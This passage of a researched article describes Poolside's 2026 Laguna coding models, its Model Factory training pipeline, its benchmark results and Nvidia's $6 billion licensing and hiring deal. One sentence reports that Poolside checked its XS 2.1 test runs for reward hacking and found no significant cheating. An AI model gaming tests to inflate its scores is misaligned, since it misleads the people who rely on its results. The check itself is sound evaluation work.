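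Work on the site went ahead anyway. Satellite images from March showed large-scale levelling of the ground for construction, according to Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026), a partly AI-written local news story. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, listed a 250-megawatt generating unit at Horizon as in pre-construction. In June PIC was still negotiating over tenants and finance.

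PIC has since hired experienced managers. Robert Bonar was chief executive by early June. On 17 August Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) named Justin Lagasse as chief financial officer. He had held the same job at Avangrid, an energy company with about $10 billion in revenue, and had arranged billions of dollars of financing. PIC needs that experience, but his appointment doesn't show that any lender has agreed to fund the project.

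In the same announcement, PIC described Horizon as a 400-megawatt data centre, a fifth of the size Warner and Kant had announced ten months earlier. Four days later, TNW gave the size as 1.2 gigawatts. PIC's figure is safer for what it is now developing, and it matches the capacity Poolside had discussed with Google. TNW's figure may describe a later stage. PIC named no tenant in August, and no replacement for CoreWeave is publicly known.

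Horizon also has to win over its neighbours, who worry about water. The founders originally promised air cooling to avoid the problem. PIC now plans to pipe liquid to the chips in a closed loop, topped up with undrinkable groundwater. The company estimates daily use at about what a farmer needs to irrigate two acres of alfalfa, and Bonar told Forbes that the toilets would use more water than the cooling. Some local activists and county officials remain sceptical, and point to other Texas disputes over data centres' use of water and power.

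In October, the groundwater district for Pecos County granted PIC two permits it needed to drill wells for Horizon into the Rustler Aquifer, according to Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026). A separate request for 970 acre-feet (about 1.2 million cubic metres) of water for a data centre met opposition at the same meeting and became a contested case.

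## The Laguna models and Nvidia's $6 billion licence

After losing the CoreWeave cluster, Poolside had to compete using the H200 chips it already had. Between April and July 2026 it released four Laguna models for coding agents. It built the smaller ones quickly and cheaply, and they did well for their size, but the largest still trailed the leading models. In August Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside had used to make the Laguna models.

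| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | H200 GPUs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | April 2026 | 225.8 billion | 23.4 billion | 6,144 |
| Laguna XS.2 | April 2026 | 33.4 billion | 3 billion | 2,048 |
| Laguna XS 2.1 | July 2026 | 33 billion | 3 billion | Not given |
| Laguna S 2.1 | July 2026 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 4,096 |

All four are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Each model can therefore store a great deal while using only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, on any one token.

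Poolside finished the main stage of training M.1 at the end of 2025, then began training XS.2 and released it five weeks later. S 2.1 took about 60 days. Kant's estimate of what Poolside's chips were worth puts the cost of an H200 at $15,000 to $20,000 a year. At that rate, five weeks on 2,048 chips would cost $3 million to $4 million, and 60 days on 4,096 chips would cost $10 million to $13 million. These rough figures leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments, which probably used more of the cluster than the final runs did.

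### The Model Factory

Poolside called its system for building models the Model Factory. It wrote in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that it invested more in improving this process than in any single model. Researchers describe every experiment in code and store it in one shared repository, along with its data and results. They can trace a piece of training text back to the document it came from, or see exactly how a colleague produced a promising result. AI agents have the same access, and Poolside used them to design and run experiments, watch for faults and analyse the results.

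Research and production also share one code base, so a researcher can put a successful idea into the next model by changing a setting. Poolside wrote its own scheduler to decide which jobs run on which chips. It places a job in less than a minute, whereas the previous scheduler could take tens of minutes. When a chip fails, the system restarts the work automatically and alerts an engineer only if that doesn't help.

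One example of this automation is how Poolside chose the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. If it is too high, training can become unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes computing power. For XS.2, Poolside tried six learning rates on small models of four sizes, with five different amounts of data, and fitted a formula to the best results:

learning rate = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

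N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Larger models and longer runs need lower learning rates. XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which gives a learning rate of about 0.00032. The small models had processed 8 million tokens per update, but XS.2 would process 24 million, so Poolside multiplied the result by the square root of three and got 0.00055. It used 0.0005 to leave a safety margin.

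Poolside took a similar approach to choosing the training data, according to *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*. Its AutoMixer trains about 60 small models, each on a different mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. It then estimates how each type of data affects each ability and proposes a better mixture. Synthetic and carefully chosen code helped most with programming, while general web text tended to hurt it. Because the system might otherwise choose too much of one useful source and repeat it excessively, Poolside penalises mixtures that differ greatly from a sensible starting mixture.

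About 13% of XS.2's training mixture was synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote or reworked. Some of it was existing text in a new form, such as an article turned into questions and answers. For other examples, Poolside extracted the reasoning implied in a document and combined it with other material. Synthetic data helped address the shortage of good text that had worried the company's founding engineers. Poolside also kept some web pages that its filters rated as mediocre, because the top-rated ones leaned too heavily towards science and reasoning. This gave it about twice as many unique tokens as stricter filtering, with no loss in performance.

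The last stage extended RLCEF, Poolside's method of rewarding code that works, from single answers to long tasks. Copies of the model take tasks from a list and work in separate sealed environments, using the same agent software as customers. Each copy reads and edits files and runs tests until it finishes. The system scores each complete attempt, discards unsuitable ones and passes the rest to the trainer, which updates the model and sends the new weights back to the copies. For M.1, this transfer took under five seconds.

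Some attempts take much longer than others, and thousands of chips would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest. Poolside therefore lets training continue while the agents work. But the model may change several times before a long attempt ends, so the trainer then learns from the behaviour of an older version. Poolside limits how out of date an attempt can be and uses a training method that tolerates some delay.

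The five-week schedule for XS.2 is good evidence that the factory worked, though it slightly overstates the system's contribution. Poolside had already spent years on the data and software, and it had learned from training M.1, which had been unstable. A new company with the same software would probably have needed longer.

### How the models compared

Poolside reported results on four tests. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs in Python projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual does the same for other programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro uses harder, longer tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work at a computer's command line. The figures below are percentages of tasks completed. Poolside published the April scores with the release and revised them in its May technical report.

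| Model | Scores dated | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | 28 April | 72.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 40.7 |
| Laguna M.1 | 25 May | 74.6 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 28 April | 79.0 | 73.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (open) | 28 April | 76.2 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 28 April | 79.6 | – | – | 59.1 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 28 April | 68.2 | 62.4 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
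| Laguna XS.2 | 25 May | 69.9 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (open) | 28 April | 73.4 | 67.2 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 28 April | 52.0 | 51.7 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 28 April | 73.3 | – | 39.5 | 29.8 |

M.1 was respectable but not at the frontier. DeepSeek's model beat it on all four tests with only 13 billion active parameters to M.1's 23 billion, so M.1 wasn't more economical either. Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range line, was further ahead. Warner had said in late 2025 that Poolside's next model would match the four leading ones. If he meant M.1, as the timing suggests, he was wrong by a wide margin.

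XS.2 reflects better on Poolside than M.1 does, and its results show that a small company could compete among models of this size. It runs on a single GPU and took roughly an eighth of M.1's computation to train, yet in April it scored only 4.3 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. It beat Google's Gemma on three of the four tests and Anthropic's small Haiku model on SWE-Bench Pro. But Qwen3.6, a Chinese model of almost the same size, was about five points ahead of XS.2 on each of the bug-fixing tests and 21 points ahead on Terminal-Bench.

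The revisions make progress harder to follow. After Poolside began serving both models with a longer context window, it advertised better scores on three of the tests but did not mention Multilingual, where M.1 fell by 4.2 points and XS.2 by 4.7. A longer window should not make a model worse at fixing bugs, so something else about the models or the tests probably changed.

The fall also makes the July upgrade look larger. In *Introducing Laguna XS 2.1* (2026), Poolside's main evidence of improvement was a 5.4-point gain on Multilingual, to 63.1%. That gain was over the May score, and the new model was only 0.7 points above the April score. Poolside did check XS 2.1's test runs for reward hacking, using an AI judge and then human reviewers, and found no significant cheating.

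### From closed models to open weights

Until April 2026 Poolside had sold its models privately, mostly to governments and other customers with strict security rules. XS.2 was its first open-weight release. Poolside at first offered M.1 only through its own service and OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, but later published the model's weights. S 2.1, also open-weight, attracted a following among Western developers.

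In *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, Kant and Warner (2026) gave two reasons for the change. They thought the West had too few open-weight models, and the open models that companies usually adapted were indeed Chinese. They also expected to improve faster if outsiders tried their work and criticised it. Such feedback had long been lacking, because Poolside's private installations had sent back almost no information about how people used the models.

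Money was probably another reason. In April the founders hoped a public release would revive their talks with investors, and it came at the end of that month, as planned. Open weights were a good way to get attention but a poor source of revenue, because anyone could run the models without paying Poolside. On its own service, the company charged only $0.20 per million tokens generated by XS 2.1.

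The move also brought Poolside closer to Nvidia, which develops the Nemotron family of open models. Poolside had trained Laguna entirely on Nvidia's chips and prepared a version of XS.2 for the newest of them. In July it moved XS 2.1 to OpenMDW, a licence that Nvidia and the Linux Foundation support for open models. XS.2's Apache licence had already let people use and change the model freely, so the switch made little practical difference to most users.

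### What Nvidia agreed to pay

Poolside told its investors about the deal in the August letter that also described the lost cluster. As TNW summarised the terms:

- Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, so Poolside can keep using the software and license it to others.
- Nvidia offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees.
- Nvidia invests another $1 billion in Poolside at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion.
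- The founders stay at Poolside.
- Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

The new investment values Poolside at $13 billion, so Nvidia's $1 billion buys about 7.7% of the company, in addition to any shares it already held. Before tax, the licence fee is about 9.6 times the $626 million that Poolside had raised by October 2024. Investors in the 2024 round paid $500 million for about a sixth of the company. If they still own a sixth and Poolside distributes the whole fee among shareholders in proportion to their stakes, they will receive about $1 billion and keep their shares.

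The deal's $12 billion valuation is strange because Poolside had failed to raise money at that price in 2025, when it still had its researchers and a plan to build frontier models. 杨 reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's report, that the figure excludes the licence fee. Nvidia was therefore valuing a company that was about to lose most of its technical staff and had not announced what it would do next. Groq, a chip designer that made a similar deal with Nvidia, was worth $3.5 billion afterwards. Since Nvidia set Poolside's price as part of a larger deal, the valuation is poor evidence of what anyone else would pay.

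### Software, staff or a way out

Nvidia did not explain why it was paying so much, and Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that the reason was unclear. The Model Factory may have been worth $6 billion. Nvidia had been an investor since 2024 and knew the company well. It was also working towards an open model with a trillion parameters, and the factory would be useful for that because it had taken XS.2 from the start of training to release in five weeks. But Poolside had already published many of the factory's methods, and parts of it began as free software. Its training program, for example, started from an open-source project to which Poolside made more than 2,200 changes.

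The job offers suggest that Nvidia mainly wanted the people. In July Kant told the Latent Space podcast that Poolside had fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including himself. If the 109 people offered jobs all came from that group, the offers covered about 95% of it. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* describes the 109 as people who worked on Laguna, which is consistent with this. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that about 100 engineers were to join the Nemotron project. The fee works out at $55 million per job offer.

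Kant and Warner told investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made to obtain a company's staff). They were right about the legal form, since Nvidia did not buy Poolside and the founders stayed. But Poolside's main asset was its research team, and losing nearly all of it comes close to a sale. Latent Space called the deal a "reverse execuhire", because in similar deals, such as Google's with Windsurf, the executives usually left and most employees stayed.

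Nvidia paid the licence fee to Poolside itself, which gave the company's investors a reason to agree. They would have received nothing if Nvidia had only hired the 109 people. Nvidia most likely wanted an experienced team together with the tools that team already used, and most of the price was probably for the combination. Nvidia could also justify paying more than another buyer, because good open models encourage more companies to run AI on their own machines, usually with Nvidia's chips.

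Nvidia had made two similar deals before. It paid the networking start-up Enfabrica about $900 million, and in December 2025 it agreed to license Groq's chip designs and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. TNW puts the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Both start-ups continued to exist, as Poolside did.

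Companies must report large mergers to the US authorities, who can block them, but a licence and a round of hiring look like ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that this is hard to challenge because antitrust law is mostly concerned with who controls a company. Nvidia gains no control over Groq from a licence that Groq can also sell to others, so the government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger without formally being one.

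The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek a fine but probably won't try to undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding innovation, which doesn't address whether it chose the structure to avoid review. A finding against Nvidia would make the Poolside deal look more doubtful too. Nvidia's case for that deal is stronger because Poolside's founders stayed, but the number of job offers weakens it.

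Nvidia sometimes buys companies outright. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. A month later it was in early talks with Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. The options included a purchase, a larger investment and another deal to license technology and hire staff. Nvidia was evidently seeking deals with companies that could strengthen open models, and its Poolside deal fits that pattern whatever the legal structure.

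The deal also let Kant and Warner leave a race they could no longer afford. Their decision to give the money to investors supports this reading. At the lost cluster's price of about $50,000 per chip, $6 billion would pay for 120,000 chips, which the founders estimated was still too few for the next year's frontier models. They may have had little choice but to give the money to investors, because chips on that scale also need data centre space that Poolside did not have, and Nvidia was hiring the people who knew how to use them.

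### The letter's new thesis

Kant and Warner gave investors a new account of where AI will make money. They expect open models to make human-level intelligence cheap and widely available, while superintelligence, which exceeds human ability, will probably stay scarce. They divide valuable problems into those that more intelligence alone can solve, such as writing software, doing accounts or proving a theorem, and those that need real-world experiments. They argued that 100,000 of the world's best minds would probably never cure cancer if they could not test their ideas.

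They expect work of the first kind to become "a low margin commodity" and the lasting profits to come from scientific discovery. A company that runs its own experiments will have data that competitors cannot copy from the web or generate on a computer.

This is a large change from their case for founding Poolside. They chose software because a computer can check it without waiting for the outside world. They now think the same advantage will make software cheap, because every competitor can use it too. The low price of XS 2.1 fits this prediction. But they acknowledged that AI companies currently earn their revenue from coding, and the best models may stay expensive if customers value their higher quality.

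The two kinds of problem are also less distinct than the letter suggests. A more intelligent system could learn more from existing results, simulate some experiments and choose better ones to run, so a company with better models might need fewer laboratories. Experiments are also expensive, and Poolside, which lacked chips in its previous field, would now need scientists, equipment and years of trials. It would have $1 billion of new money and few of the people who built its models.

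### Poolside since August

The founders told investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision". Kant, Warner and Margarida Garcia did not join Nvidia, but Kant and Warner did not say what either would do in the new company. The letter's emphasis on experiments suggests a focus on scientific research, though it contains no commitment to one. Poolside Infrastructure Company, the separate data centre business, continued with its Texas project.

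The more immediate problem for existing customers is support. A bank or defence agency that runs Poolside's software on its own machines can probably keep using it, and anyone can still download the open Laguna models. But these customers relied on Poolside's engineers to keep the system working, and the reported terms do not cover who will do that work. Poolside had struggled to support large customers even before Nvidia made its offers.
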